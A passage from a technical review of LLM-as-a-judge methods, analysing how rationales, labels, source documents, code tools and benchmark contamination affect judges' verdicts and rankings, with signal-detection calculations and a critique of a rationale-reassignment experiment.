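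Two of the 14 judges did not follow the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5 and 67.7 percent with a plausible one. It became stricter by almost the same amount with the empty explanation, so the content seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna improved with a plausible explanation, rejecting between 34.4 and 39.3 percent of wrong answers, up from 28.1 percent, and fewer correct ones. Some of that improvement also appeared with the empty explanation. On a second dataset, about objects in everyday scenes, Luna lost some of its ability to reject wrong answers, so its resistance may depend on the questions.

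JUPE tests judges whose task includes looking at an image, and a text-only judge might behave differently. Cai and colleagues also ran the judges at each provider's lowest reasoning setting. In a separate experiment, they asked the judges to reason before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

### Separating leniency from the ability to tell answers apart

In JUPE, explanations made judges accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Compared with no explanation, the original reasoning led the average judge to accept about 13 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 10 more of the 84 correct ones. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, overall accuracy fell only from 58.3 percent to between 56.4 and 56.7 percent, so accuracy alone doesn't show most of the effect.

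Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, splits such a change into two parts. It models the judge as scoring each answer by how correct it seems and accepting those above a threshold. *Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A criterion of zero favours neither verdict, and a negative one means that the judge leans towards accepting answers.

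Both come from the two rejection rates. Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.16) is about −1.

Without an explanation, the mean rates in JUPE were 42.4 and 23.3 percent. Their z values are −0.192 and −0.729, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.54, and c, half their sum, is about −0.46. With the original reasoning, the rates were 28.6 and 11.7 percent. Their z values are −0.565 and −1.190, so d′ is about 0.63 and c is about −0.88.

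With the original reasoning, the average judge became much more lenient, but its ability to separate right from wrong stayed about the same. Cai and colleagues calculated the criterion and discriminability for each judge, then averaged them. The mean criterion fell by 0.45, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. Mean discriminability rose by 0.09, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.31, so the data are compatible with a small loss, no change or a modest gain.

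The same formulas help interpret Tu and colleagues' results on Natural Questions. The values below are calculated from their published rates, and each cell lists the figure without reasoning, then the figure with reasoning.

| Judge | Who wrote the answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 84%, 96% | 1.02, 0.65 | −0.50, −1.39 |
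| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 30%, 29% | 89%, 83% | 1.73, 1.51 | −0.35, −0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 29%, 8% | 91%, 56% | 1.88, 1.59 | −0.37, +0.64 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17%, 87% | 94%, 97% | 2.50, 0.68 | −0.30, −1.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12%, 63% | 92%, 78% | 2.59, 0.42 | −0.10, −0.55 |

On Qwen3-8B's answers, the criterion changed most. Reasoning made the weak judge more lenient and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter. Discriminability fell slightly for all three judges, but only 116 of the 500 answers were correct, so falls this small could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement rose 8.2 points because it was stricter on a set of mostly wrong answers, and there is no sign that it got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

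With DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, by contrast, both judges could tell right from wrong very well when they saw only the answers, but they lost most of that ability when they read the reasoning. JUPE found no comparable loss on average, possibly because its judges' discriminability was already low, at 0.54. Another possible reason is that its explanations were at most about 100 words long and came from a small model, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning was the full reasoning of a large one.

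### From verdicts to rankings

A judge that ranks a pool compares candidates without an acceptance threshold, so it matters a great deal whether an explanation changes how lenient the judge is or how well it tells correct answers from incorrect ones. Neither study tested rankings, so the rest is inferred from their results.

Suppose a judge that sees only the conclusions in the calendar example would give A 60 points and B 50, and that any plausible rationale adds 15 points. With rationales, the scores become 75 and 65. If the judge accepted every answer above 62, it would now accept both the right answer and the wrong one. It would still rank A first, because raising every score equally doesn't change the ranking.

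Now suppose the rationale for A is a terse line about the 400 rule, which adds 5 points, while the one for B is a confident account of how leap years work, which adds 20. The scores become 65 and 70, so B moves into first place. Rationales that differ in plausibility can reorder a pool even if they raise the scores of correct and wrong answers equally on average.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate for the average case. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of d′/√2. For JUPE's mean rates, that is about 0.65 without an explanation and 0.67 with the original reasoning. Rejecting 13.8 points fewer wrong answers would be alarming in a system that accepts or rejects answers, but it could leave a ranking about as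 good as before. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, the same calculation shows the probability falling from about 0.97 to 0.62.

These are not rank AUCs in the sense used for pools, because they compare answers to different questions. The direction of the error is hard to guess. In a pool, the judge sees rival rationales together, and the argument that 1900 is an exception may help it find the flaw in the argument that every fourth year is a leap year. A judge that sees only the second argument has to think of the exception itself.

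JUPE provides some indirect evidence that rationales differ in how much they sway a judge. When wrong answers labelled "definitely incorrect" were given a plausible explanation, most stayed rejected, but 23 percent moved to "definitely correct", compared with 7 percent when the explanation was empty. Adding the same amount to every score would not easily produce this pattern. Some explanations, or some combinations of explanation and question, seem to have moved the judges a long way while others barely moved them.

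Tu and colleagues changed the plausibility of reasoning directly. They took Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions and inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the number of bones in an adult skeleton. They intended this to disrupt fluency, but the inserted sentences are themselves fluent and instead make the whole less coherent. To test the effect of factual errors, they then replaced one or more of the statements with false ones, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. Neither change altered the answer or the reasoning that led to it.

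| Judge | Accepted with original reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | One false statement, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Irrelevant statements at the start lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 30 points, and the same statements at the end lowered it by 9. Making one of them false lowered acceptance a little further for most judges, but adding more false statements did not lower it steadily. The strong judges reacted at least as sharply as the weak ones. Accepting fewer answers may be a sensible response to text that looks corrupted, but that reaction has no bearing on whether the answer is correct.

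One stray sentence like this could push a correct candidate to the bottom of a pool. The insertions were crude, though, and eight rationales from one generator will usually resemble each other far more than an intact rationale resembles a damaged one. The risk is probably greater in a pool that mixes generators. After reading the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted slightly fewer of Qwen3-8B's answers and far more of DeepSeek-V3.1's. If that difference comes from the reasoning and not from the questions or answers, a wrong candidate from the generator with more convincing reasoning could outrank a correct one from the other.

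### Warnings, self-checks and layout

Cai and colleagues tried to protect ten of their judges from persuasive explanations by adding one of five sentences to the prompt. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting the answer worked best, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 25 percent on average compared with the persuasive explanation alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first raised rejection by 13 percent. Warning the judge that the explanation might bias it, warning that the explanation might be persuasive, and asking for a summary of the explanation before the verdict were less effective.

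The effect of the conservative instruction varied widely between judges. It raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B, so anyone who adopts such an instruction should test it on the judge they plan to use.

For a ranking, the order of preference between the two instructions is probably reversed. An instruction to be conservative mainly tells the judge to use a higher threshold, and a ranking has none. If it lowers every candidate's score equally, the same candidate stays first. An instruction to solve the question first could change the ranking, because it gives the judge its own solution to compare the rationales with. But the result then depends more on whether the judge can solve the question, and a judge that reliably could would have less need for a pool of sampled answers.

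The layout of the prompt also affects the ratings. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and its explanation into a single response, the explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate. Ratings of correct answers also rose more, so this may again be mostly leniency. Still, keeping the answer in its own field takes no extra effort and makes a mismatch with the explanation easier to see.

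For most pools, then, a reasonable starting point is to show the judge the rationale, with the conclusion in a separate field. Showing only the conclusion makes most sense when the judge already knows the subject well and the generator writes convincingly even when it is wrong, as with DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to Natural Questions. A builder can find out which works better by having the judge rank the same labelled pools with and without the rationales. Those pools should come from the generator that the finished system will use, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged with little harm when shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning but failed when shown a stronger model's.

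## Hiding the correctness labels, and what the judge relies on instead

A judge that could see the correctness labels could reach a rank AUC of 1 on labelled pools, but that score wouldn't show how well it ranks the unlabelled pools it is meant for. Hiding the labels prevents this, as long as the rest of the prompt doesn't reveal them. For example, an experimenter who lists the correct candidates first and forgets to shuffle them will overrate any judge that tends to prefer whatever it reads first. Ji and colleagues also withheld the details of how the generator had produced each rationale, though the judge did see each question's identifier and subject category.

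Labels can also affect the judge's explanation. A judge told that a candidate is wrong may look for a fault and cite one it would otherwise have passed over.

### What labels did to choices and explanations

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this kind of influence on summaries. Their labels attributed each summary to either a language model or an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the document, and did not indicate whether the summary was correct. Five judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so they were similar in quality.

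The summaries stayed the same while the labels changed:

- **Blind**: no labels.
- **Truth**: the labels that the researchers treated as true. (When one model had written both summaries, even these called one of them extractive.)
- **Flip**: the same two labels, exchanged.
- **Placebo**: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After**: the flipped labels first, then the true ones once the judge had decided.

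The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred the summary that the Truth condition attributed to a language model.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

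The judges split almost evenly without labels but not with them, so the labels clearly changed their choices. It is less clear that the judges followed what the labels said, because exchanging the labels should then have reversed the preference, and all five judges still mostly chose the same summary. The paper's main text treats this Flip result as almost no movement towards the misleading label, while part of its appendix describes it as strong anchoring to that label. The meaningless badge also shifted all five judges' choices, four in one direction and Qwen2.5-7B's in the other. The safest reading is that any label in the prompt can change a choice between two nearly equal texts.

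In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time. The new labels can't be the whole reason, because Mistral-7B preferred the same summary in all 1,000 cases whether it saw the flipped labels or the true ones from the start, yet it changed its verdict in 76 percent of cases when one set replaced the other. Perhaps being asked again was enough to change the verdict, as it was for the models in Li and colleagues' experiment that gave up correct answers when asked "Are you sure?"

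The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the blind and labelled explanations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. That looks too high, since their formula would give two unrelated texts about 0.5. They also found that an explanation's wording leaned towards the label while the verdict stayed the same about 43 percent of the time for Mistral-7B, 25 to 35 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and no more than about 10 percent for the other three models.

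One remedy nearly removed the labels' effect on choices. The judge first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, the program locked the notes, and the judge then scored the summaries from the notes alone. This way, the judges called 82 to 94 percent of the pairs ties, regardless of the labels. Two human annotators had called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs ties, so the judges were right to call most pairs ties. Ties would be less useful when choosing from a pool of answers, because the program has to report one.

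These results apply only loosely to reasoning questions. Two summaries can both be good, and here they were nearly equal by design, so there was little difference in quality to outweigh the labels. A pool with one right and one wrong answer gives the judge a clearer difference to use. The study also reports no confidence intervals and uses small judges.

Physics marking is a closer comparison. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked students' answers with no solution, a correct solution, or a deliberately false one. The false solution led them to give some correct answers almost no marks, but it affected their ranking of the answers less. The rank correlation between Gemini's marks and the human marks was 0.845 with no solution and 0.744 with the false one. For Claude, it was 0.885 with the correct solution and 0.719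 with the false one. But student answers can range from hopeless to perfect, so their ranking is probably harder to disrupt than that of eight fluent candidates.

### The judge's own belief as a substitute key

A judge without an answer key may still favor a particular answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the information a judge received when checking correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and the share of correct answers that it does not flag, so 0.5 is chance level.

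| What the judge saw | Correct answers flagged as wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 20% | 0.790 |
| Question and answer | 54% | 0.645 |
| Question, answer and source text | 15% | 0.852 |
| Question, answer and reference answer | 4% | 0.919 |

Adding the question made the judge worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and compare the candidate with it. If that answer was wrong, the judge would mistake a correct candidate for an error. They don't claim to have shown this, because the prompts with and without the question also differed in wording.

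Without the question, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter. The published figures imply that it caught about 83 percent of the wrong answers with the question and 78 percent without it, and that its discriminability (d′) fell from about 1.6 to 0.85. Its score without the question was still good, but that is no reason to hide the question from a judge. An answer such as "28 days" is right or wrong only in relation to a question, so the good score probably reflects how this dataset's wrong answers are written.

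A judge can even rely on its own answer over a key it has been told to use. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then swapped the reference for a false and sometimes absurd one. For a question about a goalkeeper, for instance, the new reference could name someone who never played football. The judges were still supposed to grade against the reference, so a candidate that matched the new one counted as correct.

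On SciQ, a set of science questions, randomly swapping the reference answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 percent and Qwen3-30B's from 98.6 to 49.3. A thinking version of Qwen3-30B fell from 99.0 to 85.2, and GPT-5 from 97.6 to 95.3. A judge could score near 50 percent without guessing, because each swapped reference came with one candidate that matched it and one that gave the original answer. A judge that rejected both would score exactly 50, and one that ignored the reference and marked by the true answer would score 0. Accuracy fell most when the candidate matched the swapped reference, which suggests that GPT-4o was mostly rejecting both.

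Lee and colleagues traced the failures to the judge's own beliefs by using questions that the judge had answered wrongly. When they used the judge's own answer as the reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model probably holds weaker beliefs about. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first raised the loss to 66.2 points for random swaps, but lowered it from 22.0 to 17.8 points for plausible ones.

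GPT-5's result shows that a stronger judge can set aside its own belief and follow a reference. Label-blind judging provides no reference, so that ability is of little use there.

### Judging as a second attempt at the question

If the judge ranks candidates by comparing them with its own answer, the ranking can be only as good as that answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) gives a simple model of this. The judge solves a question with *k* possible answers and is right with probability *c*, its competence. The model assumes that the candidate doesn't influence the judge's solution, and that when the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers. Researchers can measure *c* by asking the judge the same questions without showing it any candidates.

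The model can be extended to a ranking by supposing that the judge puts the candidates that match its own answer first and orders the rest at random. Take one correct and one wrong candidate:

- With probability *c*, the judge's answer is right, and the correct candidate ranks higher.
- With probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1), the judge has made the same mistake as the wrong candidate, which then ranks higher.
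- Otherwise neither candidate matches, and each is equally likely to rank higher.

Adding half of the last probability to the first gives

rank AUC = ½ + ½ [*c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)]

With four options, a judge that solves 70 percent of such questions has an expected rank AUC of 0.8. At 40 percent it is 0.6, and at 25 percent, the rate for blind guessing, it is 0.5.

The assumption that the judge's mistakes are evenly spread is optimistic for sampled answers. If the judge solves 40 percent of the questions but its mistakes always match the wrong candidates' answer, it ranks the wrong candidate higher 60 percent of the time, and the rank AUC is 0.4 instead of 0.6. This is a particular risk when the same model writes and judges the candidates. Ji and colleagues' main judge was the same model as the generator, and it ranked candidates worse than chance on the questions that the generator rarely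 got right.

Easy questions can distort a test of the link between solving and judging, because they can make the two correlate even if the judge never uses its own answer. A judge that accepts nearly everything will be right whenever the candidate is right, and candidates are right more often on easy questions, which the judge can also solve.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) deals with this through partial correlation. For each question it records whether the judge model answers correctly (G), whether it judges the candidate correctly (J), and whether the candidate is correct (A). The correlation between G and J with A held fixed is

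r(GJ|A) = [r(GJ) − r(GA) r(JA)] / √{[1 − r(GA)²][1 − r(JA)²]}

Suppose that solving and judging correlate at 0.45, and that the candidate's correctness correlates with solving at 0.5 and with judging at 0.9. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0, so the candidate's correctness accounts for all of the correlation between solving and judging.

Ji and colleagues' comparison of what to show the judge gives some indirect evidence about rankings. The judge ranked candidates nearly as well from the answers alone as with the rationales added. Part of this performance may come from how popular each answer was among the candidates. Wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones in those pools, but three correct candidates can still outnumber those giving any single wrong answer when the other five disagree with one another. The rest of the performance has to come from the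 judge model's knowledge about the question.

Still, judging can be easier than solving. A model that forgets the 400 rule when it answers the February question may recognise the rule when a candidate states it. The re-solving model leaves out this effect because it assumes that candidates don't influence the judge's solution.

### Internal coherence and a false premise

Ji and colleagues describe their judge as assessing the coherence of each rationale. But the judge was also given the question and the answer options, so we can't tell from their ranking results whether it was checking coherence or relying on its own attempt at an answer. These two methods give different results when a rationale reasons correctly from a false premise.

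Suppose the question is on which weekday 1 March 1900 fell, given that 1 February was a Thursday. One candidate reasons as follows:

1. Every year that 4 divides is a leap year.
2. 4 divides 1900, so February 1900 had 29 days.
3. 29 days are four weeks and one day.
4. 1 March was therefore one weekday later than 1 February, a Friday.

This is the earlier leap-year argument with two more steps. A judge can check everything after the first line by arithmetic, but the first line is still false, so the conclusion is wrong, and 1 March was actually a Thursday.

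A second candidate starts from the 400 rule, counts 28 days and answers Thursday. It is as coherent as the first, so the judge can't use coherence to choose between them. Their first premises conflict, so the judge can infer that at least one of the candidates is wrong, but not which. A third candidate follows the first as far as "four weeks and one day", then makes a mistake and answers Thursday. A judge that ranked by coherence alone would put this one last, although its conclusion is correct.

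Coherence is much more useful when the wrong candidates contain slips, such as a miscounted week or a reversed sign, than when they share a misconception. Kumar and colleagues found the same limit when they had a judge look for errors in answers based on retrieved passages, without showing it the passages. When they added a program that looked for contradictions within each answer, the share of real errors that the judge found fell from 65 to 30 percent, and false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The errors contradicted the missing passages but not the rest of the answer, so a search for internal contradictions missed most of them.

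### Source documents

A source document can supply a fact that the judge lacks. If the prompt includes a page about the Gregorian calendar, the judge can identify "every year that 4 divides" as the wrong rule for leap years, even if it would have made the same mistake without the page. The judging is still label-blind because the prompt doesn't mark which option is correct. However, if the page states the answer outright, the task becomes reading comprehension.

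An example from Kumar and colleagues shows how much a judge's verdict can depend on seeing the source passages. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that it couldn't answer from the passages it had retrieved. When the judge was given only this reply, it found no error in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

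Providing the source document also made more difference than the choice of judge. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive of the three cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Most of these claims can't be checked from general knowledge, so a source may well make less difference on exam questions, which a stronger model can often answer without one.

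The document has to be relevant. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a passage from another question, it found more of the real errors than it did with no passage (76 percent, up from 61) but also raised more false alarms (20.9 per error-free answer, up from 12.4). With the right passage, it found 92 percent of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. Length mattered much less. Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, the judge found 98 percent of the errors it found with the full text.

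### Tools

A judge that runs code can calculate some things it would otherwise have to guess. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained judges that write and run Python code before choosing an answer. The judges had no reference answer while judging, though their training rewarded choices that matched known labels.

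In one test, each of two responses had to be a letter written in all capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. The trained judge's code counted 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, but found that the second was not all in capitals, so the judge chose the first. Qwen3-8B without code counted 23 and 20, then wrote that the second response had more and chose it.

On a benchmark where the judge has to pick the correct response from a pair, using code raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy from 74.8 to 78.0 percent. More than half of that gain came from one of the benchmark's five parts, which tests instructions a program can check, such as how many times a letter appears. Accuracy on GPQA science questions rose only from 58.1 to 60.2 percent, and accuracy on a set of programming problems fell slightly.

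Access to the code tool barely helped a small judge. Qwen3-8B scored 65.5 percent without it and 65.7 percent with it, while a version that Xu and colleagues had trained to use code scored 75.7 percent. Some of this gain came from the training itself, so they also trained a judge on the same data without code. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and following instructions but slightly less accurate on chat and safety.

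When choosing among several sampled answers, the trained judges also beat majority vote and RRM, a judge trained to reason in text only, across competition maths, programming and instruction-following tasks. They led RRM by 3.9 to 6.7 points on the maths and programming tasks. RRM was trained on different data, so the judges' use of code may not account for all of that lead.

A judge that can run code still relies on its own assumptions, because it chooses what to run. For the February question, it could use Python to check whether 1900 is divisible by 4, get "true", and confirm the wrong answer with more confidence. If it instead looked up the month's length in Python's calendar library, it would get 28. The library supplies a rule that the judge may lack, as a source document would.

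### Questions the judge has already seen

Leaving the answer key out of the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge has never seen it. Ji and colleagues used public benchmarks, as most studies of judges do, and a model may have seen such questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. They may also fine-tune on similar questions, or deliberately train on the benchmark to raise the model's score.

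There is some evidence that this happens. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option in multiple-choice test questions and found that some commercial models could guess it. Knowing the subject helps with the right option, but it is hard to see how anyone could reproduce a particular wrong one without having seen the question. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes another study, in which researchers wrote new questions to match the maths problems in GSM8K and found that most models scored significantly lower on the new ones.

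A judge uses a remembered answer as it would any other belief about the answer, but remembered answers inflate the test result. Suppose a judge remembers the answers to 20 percent of a benchmark's questions and ranks the pools for those questions perfectly, while its rank AUC on the rest is 0.60. If every pool counts equally, its AUC on the benchmark is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.68, but its AUC on users' new questions would be 0.60. The problem is smaller when comparing two prompts on the same questions, since the judge remembers the same answers under both.

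The most direct control is to use questions that the judge can't have seen. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to keep the questions private and publish only the scores. The other is to write questions from sources that appeared after the model's training cutoff, though this fails if the developer later trains the model on newer material.

An experimenter who needs a public benchmark can rewrite some of its questions so that the answers change. For example, the question about 1 March 1900 could ask about 1 March 2000 instead, with the weekday of 1 February adjusted to match. The generator would then write new candidates, and the judge would rank pools from both versions. If the rewritten questions are about as hard as the originals, a clear fall in rank AUC suggests that the judge was relying on memorized answers. Removing question identifiers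 from the prompt also helps, since they are irrelevant to the reasoning and could trigger recall of a file from the judge's training data.

Showing that a model has not seen a benchmark is harder to do by inspecting the model. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, found that no method of detecting exposure is consistently reliable. Asking the judge the questions without any candidates shows which ones it can already answer, but not whether it remembered the answers or worked them out. An experimenter can still report rank AUC separately for the questions the judge answered correctly and those it got wrong. The AUC for the questions it got wrong better indicates how much the judge gets from the rationales.

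## Testing whether the ranking depends on the link between rationale and conclusion

In a *reassignment test*, the experimenter moves rationales or conclusions between candidates in the same pool, without changing their wording, and has the judge rank the pool again. The ranking should get worse if the judge treats each rationale as an argument for the conclusion beside it. The change might do little harm if the judge can see the conclusions and ranks candidates against its own answer. A worse ranking therefore suggests that the judge relied on the original pairing, but the score can also fall because the rationale it ranks highest now belongs to a candidate with a different correctness label.

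### Five versions of the same pools

Ji and colleagues ran this test on 713 pools of eight candidates. Every pool contained at least one correct candidate but more wrong ones than correct ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged every pool. It ranked its own candidates for GPQA and for the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions), as well as candidates that another model, Mimo v2.5, wrote for GPQA with its optional reasoning switched off.

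From each of these three sources, the researchers took three separate samples of up to 80 questions. The first had the questions with the lowest availability, which is the share of all collected candidates that are correct. The second had questions with availability near the level at which the judge's ranking was halfway between chance and its best. The third had questions that had a good mix of right and wrong candidates and on which the judge was expected to beat chance. This selection suits a diagnosis, but it means the results don't describe an average question.

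The judge ranked every pool in five versions. Each version gave 6,488 comparisons between a correct and a wrong candidate, or about 9.1 per pool. A pool with one correct candidate has 7 such pairs, one with two has 12, and one with three has 15. An average of 9.1 therefore means that between 58 and 74 percent of the pools had only one correct candidate.

| Version | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Answer and rationale, both in place | 0.684 |
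| Answer only | 0.654 |
| Rationale only | 0.655 |
| Answers moved between candidates | 0.568 |
| Rationales moved between candidates | 0.482 |

Ji and colleagues compared each "moved" version with the version that showed only the same part. Keeping rationales with their own candidates added 0.173 (95 percent confidence interval 0.139 to 0.208), and keeping answers with their own candidates added 0.086. In the sample with the lowest availability, the intervals included zero. The researchers concluded that the judge's ranking depends on the correspondence between a rationale and the conclusion selected with it.

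That may be true, but the fall to 0.482 is weak evidence for it, because a judge that ignored the conclusions would produce the same fall.

### A judge that reads only the rationales

The five candidates for the February 1900 question are numbered by the judge's original ranking. Each of the first four candidates' rationales moves to the next candidate, and the fifth candidate's rationale moves to the first.

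| Candidate | Conclusion | Rationale after the move | What that rationale argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (28) | Olympic years are leap years | B |
| 2 | B (29) | 400 does not divide 1900 | A |
| 3 | A (28) | Every year that 4 divides is a leap year | B |
| 4 | B (29) | No year ending in two zeros is a leap year | A |
| 5 | B (29) | Leap years come four years apart | B |

Suppose the judge ignores the conclusions and ranks the five arguments as it did before. The argument about 400 still comes first, but it now belongs to candidate 2, whose conclusion is wrong. The candidates are therefore ranked 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. Candidates 1 and 3 have the correct conclusion, so a correct candidate ranks above an incorrect one in only two of the six pairs. Rank AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.33, even though the judge's ranking of the arguments hasn't changed.

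The expected fall in a pool of eight takes a little arithmetic, which Ji and colleagues don't give. Suppose a correct candidate's own rationale ranks first. The average position in the pool is 4.5, so this rationale is 3.5 places better than average. When every rationale moves, the candidate receives one of the other seven, whose average position is (2 + 3 + … + 8)/7 = 5. That is half a place worse than average, or one seventh of 3.5 in the opposite direction. The same ratio holds for any starting position. Since rank AUC changes in proportion to the average position of the correct candidates, its distance from 0.5 also changes sign and shrinks to a seventh:

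rank AUC after the move = 0.5 − (rank AUC before the move − 0.5)/7

Starting from 0.655, this gives 0.5 − 0.155/7, or about 0.478. The calculation assumes that correctness stays with the original candidate and that the candidate is equally likely to receive any of the other seven rationales.

It also assumes that every rationale moves, and the description of the procedure doesn't make clear whether this happened. Ji and colleagues used a fixed permutation within each pool and rotated "identity permutations" by one position so that content moved. They may have rotated every pool by one position, or they may have shuffled each pool and rotated only those that the shuffle left unchanged. A random shuffle returns a rationale to its own candidate one time in eight, which is just enough to bring the expected rank AUC back to 0.5.

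A judge that reads only rationales should lose 0.177 if every rationale moves and 0.155 under a random shuffle. The observed score of 0.482 lies between the scores these losses predict, and the published interval for the loss, 0.139 to 0.208, includes both. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a judge that checks each rationale against its conclusion from one that reads only the rationales.

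The result at the lowest availability fits the same explanation. If the judge's preference among rationales is no better than chance, as it was in the main experiment when correct answers were rarest, there is no advantage to remove by moving the rationales. But this sample had at most 240 questions across the three sources, so there could still be a modest effect even though the interval includes zero.

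In a sense, the claim about correspondence is true by construction, because the output of the main rankings depended on a stored link between rationale and conclusion that the judge never saw.

### A judge that checks only consistency

A judge at the opposite extreme checks only whether each candidate's rationale supports its displayed conclusion. It ranks every candidate that passes above every candidate that fails, and orders each group at random. Nearly all candidates in an untouched pool pass, including wrong ones, since a false argument for 29 days is as consistent with B as a true argument for 28 days is with A. This judge scores about 0.5, so checking consistency can't by itself explain the 0.684 that Ji and colleagues found with both parts in place.

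Some candidates, such as candidate 5 in the table above, stay consistent by chance after the rationales are moved, because their new rationale argues for the same conclusion. Whether this happens more often to correct or wrong candidates depends on how the answers are distributed.

Consider a pool of two correct and six wrong candidates in which every rationale moves. A correct candidate stays consistent only if it receives the other correct candidate's rationale, which happens one time in seven. If all six wrong candidates give the same answer, each of them stays consistent five times in seven. For a judge that sorts candidates into two groups,

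rank AUC = ½ + ½ (share of correct candidates that pass − share of wrong candidates that pass)

which here is ½ + ½ (1/7 − 5/7), or about 0.21. If the six wrong candidates all give different answers, none of them can pass, and the result is ½ + ½ (1/7), or about 0.57.

| Answers of the six wrong candidates | Wrong candidates that stay consistent | Rank AUC of a consistency-only judge |
|---|---|---|
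| All the same | 5 in 7 | 0.21 |
| Two for each of three answers | 1 in 7 | 0.50 |
| All different | none | 0.57 |

The same judge, using the same method, can score well below chance or somewhat above it, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed. An average over many pools is therefore weak evidence about consistency checking unless the experimenter also knows that distribution.

GPQA questions have four options, so six wrong candidates can't all give different answers, and this judge's expected score on such a pool is at most 0.50. In most of the pools Ji and colleagues used, only one candidate is correct. That candidate can never stay consistent, because no other rationale argues for its answer. If the seven wrong candidates are spread as evenly as possible over the three wrong options, about 20 percent of them stay consistent, and the expected score is about 0.40. A less even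 spread lowers the score further.

The observed 0.482 is closer to the score expected from a judge that reads only rationales. This isn't decisive, because a real judge may do some of both and the other pools came from an exam with different numbers of options. Someone with the stored pools could test this further by calculating the score expected from each kind of judge on each pool and checking which prediction fits better.

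### What the moved answers add

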